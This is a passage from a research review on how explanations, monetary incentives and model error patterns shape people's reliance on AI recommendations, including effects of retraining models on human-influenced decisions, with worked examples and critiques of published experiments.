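Study 5 measured how much money 76 people would give up to have an explanation. It used cognitive effort discounting, in which people choose between a harder task for a fixed reward and an easier task for a smaller one. The smaller reward changes after each choice until the person has no clear preference.

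Participants chose between two maze tasks. The harder one paid 100 credits and gave only the AI's recommendation. The easier one added an explanation and paid 50 credits at first. If a participant chose the easier task, the next offer for it was meant to fall, and if they refused it, the offer rose. After five choices, the researchers took the gap between the final offer and 100 credits as the value of the explanation, so someone who ended at 70 credits was counted as valuing it at 30.

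Half of the participants compared highlighted paths in easy and medium mazes, and valued them 17.0 credits more in medium mazes (95% credible interval 5.2 to 28.7). The other half compared highlighted paths with written directions in medium mazes, and valued the highlighted paths 18.6 credits more (9.5 to 27.8). Both results fit the cost-benefit account, in which an explanation is worth more when it saves more work.

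In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so people would give up about 1.9 cents, or about six seconds' pay at $12 an hour, to have a highlighted path instead of written directions. In easy mazes, 100 credits were worth only 5 cents, so the difference between easy and medium mazes is larger in money than in credits. For example, someone who valued the path at 20 credits in an easy maze and 37 in a medium one would give up 1 cent and 3.7 cents, respectively.

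Medium mazes were therefore harder and also had a higher reward. The higher reward alone probably doesn't explain the result in credits, because if the path had saved the same effort in both sizes, it would have been worth a smaller share of the larger reward. But the study can't show how the value of an explanation changes when only the reward rises.

The paper's formula for adjusting the offers also seems to contain a mistake. After a person chooses the explanation, the formula sets the next offer at the average of the last two. Someone who accepts 50 credits and then 25 would next get an offer of 37.5, when the offer should fall. If the software used this formula, the measured value of an explanation could not have exceeded about 67 credits for anyone, which would be more likely to hide differences than to create them.

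Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people overrely strategically. Their Study 5 shows that people will give up money for an easier task, but it didn't measure whether they used the explanations to catch errors.

### When looking is optional

In most experiments, the explanation appears whether or not people want it. Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, let people decide whether to ask for one. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes how 363 business students played hosts setting the price of a short-term rental. They knew similar units had rented for $110 to $170. They first chose a price, then received a recommendation from a human or an AI advisor, and could ask for an explanation before choosing a final price.

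Only half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than they asked the human. The researchers suggest that people may not expect to understand an AI's explanation, in which case not asking saves effort.

Students followed recommendations to lower their price less often than recommendations to raise it, though the difference was smaller when the advisor was an AI. Asking for an explanation had little effect on whether they followed the recommendation. The students who asked may have already been more doubtful, which could hide a benefit of the explanations. Since every recommendation would have increased expected revenue, the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped students reject bad advice.

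### Not wanting to know

People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this with decisions about real $10,000 loans. Altiorem's summary of the paper describes two reasons for wanting an explanation. One is accountability, such as finding out whether a borrower's race affected the prediction. The other is to make a better decision by combining the prediction with what one already knows.

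The first experiment was about accountability. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 online participants reviewed pairs of loan requests from unemployed people. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve only the safer one. According to Altiorem, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

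In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

The difference in avoidance almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), specified odd or even phone numbers. The abstract of the 2026 paper states that the effect "faded", a slightly weaker claim than "disappeared" in the November 2025 version, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reproduces.

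When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan therefore interprets avoiding explanations as consistent with wilful ignorance. People could earn more by following the AI, and following it was easier if they didn't know how it had reached its prediction.

Some people may have had no use for the explanation. A person who has decided to maximise her bonus already knows which loan to approve, while someone on fixed pay may want to consider fairness. In that case, too, the difference would disappear once race and gender were no longer involved. Showing everyone the explanation could distinguish the two accounts. People who had no use for it would still follow the AI, while some of those who had been avoiding it would stop following the AI.

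The two groups also differed in how much they could earn, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tying pay to repayment. But it does show that performance pay won't necessarily make people examine a recommendation more closely. In the checking formula, a higher reward makes checking more worthwhile because finding an error raises the person's pay, but finding out that a profitable recommendation is unfair doesn't raise it.

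### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. The plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), called for 1,000 participants to predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation of the main reason. They bid once with no further information, then again after learning that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme.

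This private information should make the explanation more valuable. The high-risk label is probably misleading if the AI based it on the gap, but still useful if the AI based it on something else. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting in the first and an 80% chance in the second. Without the explanation, a participant can only guess and will be right half the time. With it, she will be right 80% of the time. If a correct prediction earns $1, the explanation is worth 30 cents to her.

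Participants instead bid 25.6% less after learning about the training programme. Bids rose by 23.7% among people who had first worked through a short guide to this reasoning. Everyone bid in the same order, so being asked twice could explain some of the fall, but it wouldn't explain the rise among people who had the guide. People may have felt that knowing the reason for the gap was explanation enough. Without the guide, having money at stake didn't lead them to see why the explanation was useful.

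### Showing what the model has earned

A designer can show users how well a model has performed instead of explaining how it works. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 609 online participants. Each ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves every day before knowing the demand. They received $2.75 plus a bonus proportional to their total profit.

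In 30 of the 45 rounds, participants in five of the six groups chose an order, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their own order or switched to the algorithm's. One of these five groups received only a general description of the algorithm. Three others learned why it made its recommendations, how it calculated them, or both. The fifth saw the algorithm's cumulative earnings beside their own.

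| Information about the algorithm | Rounds in which people followed it | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it recommends an order | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates the order | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Cumulative earnings | 48.2% | 4.84 |

The algorithm usually did better than the participants, who would have earned about 10% more profit on average by always following it. Yet people who learned both why and how it worked followed it significantly less often than those given a general description. People who learned only how it worked also followed it less often, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.074). Based partly on participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues suggest that understanding the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves.

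Showing the algorithm's earnings significantly raised trust, but the increase in how often people followed it was not significant (p = 0.44). The researchers recruited the participants who saw these earnings in September 2022, four months after the others, so differences between the groups may explain some of the higher trust.

When daily demand was harder to predict, ranging from 50 to 950 loaves rather than from 450 to 550, people also followed the algorithm more often (48.3% against 37.5%) but trusted it less (3.82 against 4.82).

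Seeing both sets of earnings should help people judge whether the model is better than they are, which they need to know to apply the acceptance rule. It doesn't help them identify the days when the model is wrong. The researchers suggest that combining explanations with an earnings display could increase trust and use, but no group received both. Everyone's bonus depended on profit, so the experiment also can't show whether the display would matter more with higher pay.

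### Do cheap checks and high stakes reinforce each other?

The checking formula implies that an explanation that exposes errors becomes more valuable as the reward rises. Its effect on overreliance is less simple. Take the earlier worked example, in which checking takes 1 cent of effort and catches half of the errors, or 90% with a good explanation. The formula then predicts these rates of overreliance:

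| Reward for a right answer | No explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 100% | 100% |
| 6 cents | 100% | 10% |
| 60 cents | 50% | 10% |

When the pay is 3 cents, checking isn't worth the effort even with the explanation. At 6 cents, it is worthwhile only with the explanation, which reduces overreliance by 90 percentage points. At 60 cents, people check either way, and the explanation reduces overreliance by 40 points. Pay and explanations therefore strengthen each other's effects up to a point, beyond which each reduces the other's effect. The changes would be more gradual in a real group, because people differ in how much they mind the effort.

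None of the experiments so far can confirm this pattern. Study 4 had only two bonuses and didn't test the interaction. In Chan's loan experiment, examining the AI's reasons didn't help people earn their bonus, and in the bread shop, knowing how the algorithm worked didn't show people which recommendations would turn out badly.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could show how explanations and money act together. Researchers could give people hard mazes and randomly assign them to one of 12 groups, combining three types of explanation (none, written directions or a highlighted path) with four bonuses for each correct maze. Each person would stay at one bonus throughout, to avoid the comparison between bonus rates in Study 4. The AI would be right on 16 of 20 mazes, and participants would get no feedback during the test. Another group would solve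 the mazes without the AI.

The bonuses should depend on how long checking takes, which a pilot study could measure. Suppose checking takes 5 seconds with a highlighted path, 30 seconds with written directions and 90 seconds with neither. If time is worth $12 an hour and the AI is wrong on one maze in five, checking starts to pay at bonuses of about 8 cents, 50 cents and $1.50. Bonuses of zero, 20 cents, $1 and $3 would fall on either side of each of these thresholds. People who care about being right would start checking at lower bonuses, so the pilot should also test a few bonus amounts.

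If the cost-benefit account is right, the highlighted path should reduce overreliance most at 20 cents and less at $3, while written directions should begin to help at around $1. If people treat explanations as signs of competence, both formats should increase acceptance of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The researchers would need to measure both kinds of acceptance and report the interaction in percentage points as well as log-odds.

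The experiment would have to be much larger than Study 4, because testing whether the effect of an explanation changes with pay means comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error. If individual overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in the effect between two bonuses would require about 170 people per group, or roughly 2,050 across the 12 groups.

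Another version could show the highlighted path only to people who press a button. A maze path reveals nothing morally awkward, so a larger bonus should make more people press the button. If fewer people pressed it, wilful ignorance couldn't be the reason.

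## Why do people respond differently to models that are equally useful?

Explanations and pay can change how people use the same model. An employer might also get better or worse decisions by replacing a model with an equally accurate one, even if the staff, pay and explanations stay the same. The two models may make different mistakes, and people catch some mistakes more easily than others.

### The collaborative characteristic function

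Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, introduced a way of writing this down. A model's utility, U(M), is the average value of its own answers, measured against the best possible ones. The collaborative characteristic function gives the expected utility of the decisions people make with the model's help:

Δ(U(M), M) = U(M) + δ_M

The last term, δ_M, measures how much people improve on the model's answers. If it is negative, they would have done better to copy the model every time.

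Sühr and colleagues include both the model M and its utility U(M) in their formula, even though M determines U(M), because equal utility doesn't guarantee "equal collaborative reactions from humans". The formula therefore allows two models that are each right 80% of the time to lead the same group of people to different final scores.

The paper states this point but doesn't test it. Its experiment used a packing puzzle and six models, whose average utilities all differed, ranging from 0.717 to 0.920 of the best possible value.

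The value of δ_M also depends on the users and their working conditions. Sühr and colleagues list explanations and monetary incentives among the things that can change it. A bank therefore can't assume that a model will help its loan officers as much as it helped another bank's.

### Two models that are right 80% of the time

Suppose loan officers use two models, A and B, on the same 100 applications.

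| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 80 | 80 |
| Right recommendations that officers override | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers correct | 15 | 5 |
| Final decisions that are right | 90 | 80 |
| δ_M | +10 | 0 |
| Overreliance | 25% | 75% |
| Underreliance | 6% | 6% |

In a two-answer task, δ_M is the number of model errors people correct minus the number of correct model answers they change to wrong ones. With model B these numbers are equal, so the officers could have made as many correct decisions with less work by accepting every recommendation. If they kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at their current rates, model B would have to be right about 95% of the time for them to make 90 correct decisions.

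The officers may do better with model A because its mistakes all concern self-employed applicants, so they have learned to read those files closely. Or model A may fail on files that people find easy, while model B fails on files that people also find hard. The officers could then trust both models equally and still get different results. Models can also differ in how easily people understand them, as with the interpretable and opaque algorithms that one retailer used.

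### Errors that people can learn to expect

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to study how people learn where a model fails. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Workers saw the result after each object.

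The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, such as on small circles. If Marvin was right on 80 objects out of 100, a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents. One who knew which 20 to avoid would earn $3.20.

Workers scored higher when a single description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider. Learning could be gradual. For one worker, Marvin failed on all small circles, but she first learned to avoid the red ones and later the blue ones. She then made another mistake on a red one before treating all small circles alike.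 Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

The researchers also varied how reliably the pattern predicted errors. In three versions, Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, either on all of them, on 85% or on 70%. Workers' choices improved steadily with practice in all three. In the messiest version, Marvin failed on 85% of the fitting objects and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

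Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance. But they don't list the accuracy of each version, and these versions would have been equally accurate only if they used different mixes of objects. For Marvin to be right 80% of the time, 20% of objects would have to fit the pattern in the cleanest version, but only about 7% in the messiest. Workers using the messiest version would therefore have had far fewer chances to learn the pattern.

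Even people who already know the pattern earn less from it when it is messier. Outside the pattern, accepting a recommendation earns 4 cents in the cleanest version but only 1 cent on average in the messiest, because 15% of those recommendations are wrong. The lower performance may therefore come partly from the pattern being less useful, not only from it being harder to learn. An employer would care about both problems, but training could help only with the learning.

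Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, leaving about 19. Some of those removed may have been honest workers who hadn't found the pattern, so the results may make the pattern look easier to learn than it is. Few researchers have followed this up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

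### Updates that break a familiar pattern

When developers update a model, what people have learned about it can become wrong. Bansal and colleagues studied this in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy*, a more accurate model can worsen a team's performance if it makes new errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old one. The researchers measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right.

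Suppose a model is wrong about all 20 applicants with short credit histories and right about the other 80. A loan officer has learned to decide those 20 herself, and gets 18 right. The bank then considers two updates to the model, and she would keep deciding applicants with short credit histories herself under either one.

| | Old model | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
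| Right on 20 short credit histories | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Right on 80 other applications | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Backward compatibility | n/a | 100% | 87.5% |
| Officer's final accuracy | 98% | 98% | 88% |

The updates are equally accurate, but the bank loses ten good decisions with one of them. The officer could recover some of those decisions by learning where the new errors occur, if the errors follow a pattern and she finds out about them, which in lending may take years. The compatible update doesn't help her either until she learns which short credit histories she can now leave to the model.

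In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the new model was more accurate than the old one, so the two were not equally useful. The team's utility fell even though the model's rose, which is a stronger warning against judging a model by accuracy alone than a comparison of equally useful models would give. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising errors the old model didn't make during training, though this usually makes the new model somewhat less accurate.

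### False alarms and misses

A detection program can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, with little change in accuracy.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails. The versions were equally accurate, but one avoided false alarms and the other avoided misses. People generally thought worse of the version that avoided false alarms, and the type of error affected how accurate they thought the assistant was.

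Two equally accurate versions of the assistant may differ in usefulness, because false alarms and misses may take different amounts of time to handle. Suppose each version makes 20 errors in 100 emails. The first makes 15 false alarms and 5 misses, and the second makes 5 false alarms and 15 misses. If dismissing a false alarm takes 5 seconds and dealing with a missed request takes a minute, users lose about 6 minutes to errors with the first version and 15 with the second. People may simply have preferred the version that saved them more time.

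Even if both kinds of error are equally harmful, people might correct false alarms more often than misses, because a false alarm appears on the screen and a miss produces no alert. If people corrected 80% of false alarms and 20% of misses, and never overrode a right answer, they would finish with 93 emails handled correctly using the version with more false alarms and 87 using the other. The version with more misses would do better in a task where people easily find what the model missed but can't tell whether an alarm is false. Developers should therefore find out which errors their users can catch before deciding which kind to reduce.

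Kocielnik and colleagues compared people's opinions of the assistant, which are a weak guide to how they use it. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines both trust and dependence in a simulated task where people avoid drone collisions with help from an imperfect aid.

### Agreement with the user's own views

People often treat someone who resembles them, or usually agrees with them, as a more reliable source. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether people do the same with models. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. The researchers built two models that were each right 66% of the time on test cases but disagreed about some defendants.

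In the first phase, participants judged 15 defendants, giving their own prediction before seeing a recommendation. The two models disagreed on ten hard cases, so the software could show a recommendation that either matched or contradicted the participant's prediction. The researchers used this to make the advice match some participants' predictions on nine of the ten cases, others' on five, and others' on only one. Some participants also learned the true outcome after each case. In the second phase, everyone judged 15 new defendants with advice from the same model and no feedback.

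The analysis covered 493 people in 18 groups, after the researchers excluded 369 who failed attention checks. Earlier agreement between participants and the model had no clear effect on how often they followed it in the second phase. Among those without feedback, people who had seen five matches switched to the model's answer 9 percentage points more often than people who had seen one, but the evidence was weak (one-sided p < 0.07). The difference was statistically significant when the researchers looked only at difficult cases. Nine matches didn't increase reliance further, although a simple preference for agreement would predict an increase.

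Agreement affected confidence more clearly. Without feedback, people who had seen five matches rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had seen one, but with feedback the two groups did not detectably differ. Feedback also made people rely less on the model. Among people who had seen one match, those given feedback later agreed with the model in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for those given none.

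This experiment held utility equal more convincingly than the others, because everyone used the same model in the second phase. The advice in the first phase was similar but not identical in quality. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and advice that matches a participant's answer is right exactly when the participant is. Participants got 45% of the hard cases right. If that figure applies to their first answers, the advice was right on about 46% of hard cases for people whose answers it matched nine times and 54% for people whose answers it matched once.

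Ignoring agreement on hard cases may be sensible. Suppose a participant wonders whether a model is right 90% or 60% of the time. If she is only guessing, either model will agree with her half the time, so she learns nothing from agreement. If she is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the 90% model will agree with her in 82% of cases and the 60% model in 58%, so agreement is useful evidence. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Lu and Yin (2021) that focused on cases where people were confident and did find that they used agreement to judge a model's reliability.

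The experiment also varied the rewards in the second phase. Some participants earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a re-arrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none. Others had these amounts reversed, and the rest earned 27 cents for any correct prediction. Uneven rewards make equally accurate models differ in usefulness, because a model that is good at spotting re-arrests is worth more to someone who earns double for predicting them correctly.

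The rewards should also change people's predictions. Someone who earns double for correctly predicting re-arrest should predict it whenever its probability is above a third, while someone with the opposite rewards should predict it only when the probability is above two-thirds. Yet before seeing the model's advice, participants in all three groups predicted re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases. The rewards didn't detectably change their reliance on the model either.

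Most participants understood the rewards, since 90% reported them correctly afterwards. But they may not have worked out how to respond. Only 40% of the defendants had been re-arrested, so a participant paid 36 cents for each correct prediction of no re-arrest could have averaged 21.6 cents a case by always predicting it. Being right about 66% of each group would have earned only about 19 cents a case. The researchers also suggest the rewards may have been too small, although they had already raised them after finding no effect in a pilot study on loans.

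### Consistent and changeable advice

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) compared algorithms that earned the same rewards in different ways in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*. Participants repeatedly chose among ten boxes, each of which gave points that varied around its own fixed average. They had to balance exploration (trying boxes to learn how many points they gave) against exploitation (staying with the best box found so far).

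The algorithm gave each box a score and recommended the highest:

score = expected points + φ × uncertainty about the box's average

A high φ makes little-known boxes more attractive, so the advice changes more often. The researchers used values of 0.4, 1.4 and 3.3. In 10,000 simulated tasks, the lowest and highest values both yielded about 61 points per choice, and the middle one yielded about 62.

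The analysis covered 587 people, who did three tasks alone and then three more, most of them with advice. Each task had 70 choices, and participants earned more money for more points.

| Algorithm | Points in simulation | Choices matching the advice, of 70 | Points earned with advice | Rated helpfulness, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 61 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 62 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 0.65 |
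| Explorative | 61 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 0.45 |

One caption in the paper describes the matches as percentages, but the regression results make sense only if they are counts.

Participants followed the explorative algorithm much less often than the exploitative one, although both performed equally well on their own. Some matches between advice and choice are coincidences, because an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box a person was about to choose anyway. Bao and colleagues therefore also fitted a model of each participant's choices that separated the influence of the advice from that of the box's past rewards, with similar results.

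Bao and colleagues estimated how much each participant explored when working alone. People were most willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did. They weren't more willing to follow one that explored about as much as they did, so similarity didn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people take steady advice as a sign of expertise and see frequent changes as randomness, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

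The two algorithms performed equally well when they followed their own recommendations, but participants' choices affected what the algorithms recommended next. When a participant ignored a suggestion to try an unfamiliar box, the algorithm's estimate for that box stayed uncertain, so it kept recommending exploration. This made the explorative algorithm look even more erratic to the people who were already ignoring it.

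The large difference in how often people followed the advice had little effect on their earnings. People advised by the exploitative algorithm earned only 0.5 points more per choice than people advised by the explorative one, which wasn't a significant difference. People without advice earned 58.9 points, and even perfect use of the advice would have added only about 2, so following it on an extra 32% of choices should be worth roughly 0.7 points. The experiment is good evidence that equally useful models can produce different reliance, but it doesn't show that they produce decisions of different quality. Differences in reliance would have a large effect on quality only if the advice were much better or worse than what people would do without it.

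### Choosing between models

Accuracy on test cases measures how good a bank's decisions would be if its officers always followed the model. If they sometimes override it, the bank also needs to know which of the model's errors they will correct and which of its correct recommendations they will reject.

Bansal and colleagues' 2020 paper, which introduced the model behind the acceptance rule, showed formally that the most accurate model isn't always the best teammate. Take the flawless user from their earlier example, who earns 1 unit for each right answer and loses 1 for each wrong one. She accepts recommendations that have at least a 75% chance of being right and solves the rest herself at a cost of half a unit each. Suppose that for each of two models, C and D, she can tell which of 100 cases are clear and which are doubtful.

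| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 50 clear cases | 49 | 45 |
| Right on 50 doubtful cases | 30 | 37 |
| Model's accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| User's final accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Value after effort and penalties | 73 | 65 |

Model D is more accurate than Model C overall, but its advantage is on doubtful cases, which the user solves herself. Model C is more accurate on the cases where she relies on the model. A company that chose by overall accuracy would pick D and get four more wrong decisions than with C.

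*Beyond Accuracy* recommends that when two models are about equally accurate, developers should choose the one whose errors are less random. If that model is slightly less accurate, they should weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes users would avoid. This seems reasonable, but the evidence comes mainly from a game in which users had no knowledge of the task. Loan officers might catch scattered errors because they know about lending, but miss a simple pattern of errors because nobody tells them how the loans turned out.

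A more reliable approach is to let a sample of users try each model on past cases with known outcomes. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% correct decisions would require about 200 decisions per model. A difference between 88% and 85% would require about 2,000. These figures assume independent decisions, so a trial would need more if each user made many of them. The trial should also run long enough for users to learn each model's habits, and give them only the feedback they would get at work. Otherwise, a model may do well in the trial because its errors are easier to learn there than on the job.

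## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

A trial on past cases shows how well people work with one version of a model. Companies usually replace that version eventually, and they may train the next one on decisions people made with the old one's help. Each new version should be better than the last if people correct more mistakes than they add, and worse if they add more than they correct. The company may not notice if the models are getting worse.

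### Training on answers that may be wrong

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company whose model predicts diagnoses. Establishing every patient's true diagnosis could require several specialists, so the company treats the doctors' diagnoses as correct. It deploys a model, collects the diagnoses doctors make with the model's help, trains a new model to match them, and deploys that one. The company judges each model by how well it matches the doctors' diagnoses, so a model that reproduced all of them, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

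The analysis assumes perfect learning, meaning that each new model is exactly as good as the decisions it was trained on. The collaborative characteristic function, Δ, gives the quality of the decisions people make with a model, so each round works like this:

quality of decisions = Δ(quality of the current model)

quality of the next model = quality of those decisions

The learning path is the quality of people's decisions, round by round. It depends on the first model and on how people respond to each model. A stable point is a level of quality that stays the same in every later round because people no longer improve or worsen the model's answers overall.

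If people never make a model's answers worse, quality can only rise or stay level from one round to the next, because each new model starts at the quality of the last decisions. Quality has an upper limit, and the framework ignores improvements below a minimum size, so the path must reach a stable point after a finite number of rounds. By the same reasoning, if people never improve on a model's answers, quality can only fall or stay level until it reaches a stable point.

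A stable point can be bad. If doctors accepted every recommendation, any model would be stable, and quality would stay at the first model's level. There can also be several stable points if people improve some models and worsen others. For example, people might improve on models that are right more than 75% of the time but be misled by weaker ones. Retraining would then improve a company's model if it started at 80% and worsen it if it started at 70%.

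Some paths may never settle at a stable point. Sühr and colleagues show that such a point exists if the characteristic function is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a blog post on a related theory, questions whether such conditions always hold when people oversee models, since a small change in a model might greatly change how people respond.

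### How overreliance adds up over several rounds

For a two-answer task, the accuracy formula from the start of this report also shows where the path ends, if people's overreliance and underreliance stay the same. At the stable point, the errors people correct exactly balance the right answers they reject:

stable accuracy = (1 − overreliance) / (1 − overreliance + underreliance)

A doctor might, like Marta the loan officer, accept 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, 84% of the doctor's decisions are right. Retraining the model on those decisions raises this to 86%. It reaches 87% after a second round and levels off at about 89% with further rounds.

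Now suppose persuasive explanations raise her overreliance to 90% and leave her underreliance at 5%. In the first round, 78% of her decisions are right, six points fewer than before. The figure falls to about 69% by the tenth round and eventually settles at 67%. A six-point difference in a single trial would eventually grow to 22 points.

In practice, the rates would change because each new model makes different mistakes. If the doctor always misjudges the same kinds of case, a model that copies her perfectly will make exactly the mistakes she can't see. She will accept them all, and quality will stop at 84% after one round. If her mistakes are random, many may cancel out in training, and the new model could be better than she is.

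People's mistakes are probably less random after they see a recommendation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier research which found that people who corrected machine-made labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled everything themselves. In their own experiment, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules to detect. A model trained on their answers would probably make fewer simple errors but keep many of the conceptual ones.

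### The knapsack experiment

To measure a characteristic function, researchers need a task where they know the best answer. Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. A computer can find the best set, but this is hard for people, especially in this experiment, where more valuable items tended to be heavier.

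The researchers recruited 1,408 online participants in the UK and analysed data from 1,289, after excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Each person solved ten problems, with 18 items and a three-minute limit per problem. Their score was the value they packed as a percentage of the best possible value. Choosing items at random until the bag was full would score about 60%.

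Of these participants, 776 saw recommendations from one of six models, and a comparison group of 117 saw none. Everyone in these groups earned £2 if they averaged at least 70%, plus 10p for each percentage point above that.

| Model's own score | Participants | Difference from having no recommendation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7% | 64 | −1.3 |
| 80.0% | 78 | +0.1 |
| 84.4% | 194 | +0.5 |
| 88.4% | 179 | +1.5 |
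| 89.9% | 70 | +2.5 |
| 92.0% | 191 | +2.1 |

The last column adjusts for how long people spent on each problem. Without that adjustment, people scored 90.9% with no model, 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the best. The best model scored about 20 points higher than the weakest, but people scored only about 3 points higher with it.

People with the weakest model improved on its answers by 17.5 points, so they weren't just copying it. They may still have done slightly worse than they would have alone, but this drop isn't statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.147). It is significant in the time-adjusted analysis, but the margin of error there is less than half that of the simple comparison, and the adjustment alone seems unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

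The screen showed the values of both the recommended selection and the participant's own, yet participants sometimes submitted a selection worth less than the recommended one. Participants followed better models more often, but when they didn't follow a better model, they were also much more likely to submit something worse than its recommendation. If everyone had submitted the better of the two selections, both the scores and the stable point would have been higher.

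The bonus gave people little reason to switch. It depended on the average over ten problems, so one extra percentage point on a single problem was worth 1p, or about three seconds' pay at the study's average hourly rate. Some participants may have decided that switching wasn't worth the trouble, and others may have preferred their own work, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Bonuses for better packing

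The experiment also compared four bonus levels among people who saw no recommendations. Each group of about 100 people earned either no bonus or 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. People without a bonus averaged 89.7%. The other averages ranged from 88.6% with the 20p bonus to 90% with the 10p bonus, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Misunderstanding the bonus probably doesn't explain this. The comparison group of 117 people also had the 10p bonus, but took a quiz to make sure they understood it. They scored 0.9 points higher than the original 10p group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268).

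The total payments were large for a short online study. Someone who averaged 90% with the 20p bonus earned £4 on top of the basic £2. But people scored about 90% without any bonus, so most of that money rewarded what they would have done anyway. One more percentage point on a single problem was worth only 2p. Most participants also said they had tried hard, so skill may have limited their scores.

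Because these groups saw no recommendations, the bonus comparison can't show whether money changes how people rely on a model. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the characteristic function in this task doesn't vary with monetary incentives, a stronger claim than their data support. They acknowledge that researchers still need to study bonuses and recommendations together.

Beck and colleagues asked workers to check AI suggestions and offered half of the workers an extra £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often workers accepted wrong suggestions. But the offer was worth only 7.5p to a worker with an average chance of winning, and the researchers note that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

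Effort had a clearer effect than money in that experiment. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure accepted more incorrect suggestions, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Their accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A company that needs corrected figures to retrain its model may therefore find that its workers accept more of the model's errors.

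### From 72% to 92%

The table uses the knapsack results to trace a possible learning path, starting with the weakest model and assuming perfect learning. The interpolated value comes from a straight line between people's scores with the weakest and best models.

| Round | Model's score | People's score with it | Basis for people's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 89.4% | Measured |
| 2 | 89.4% | About 92.2% | Interpolated |
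| 3 | About 92.2% | About 92.6% | Measured with a model scoring 92.0% |

Sühr and colleagues estimate the stable point at around 92%, because people improved on the best model by only 0.5 points. That improvement was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.46), and the true stable point could be slightly higher or lower.

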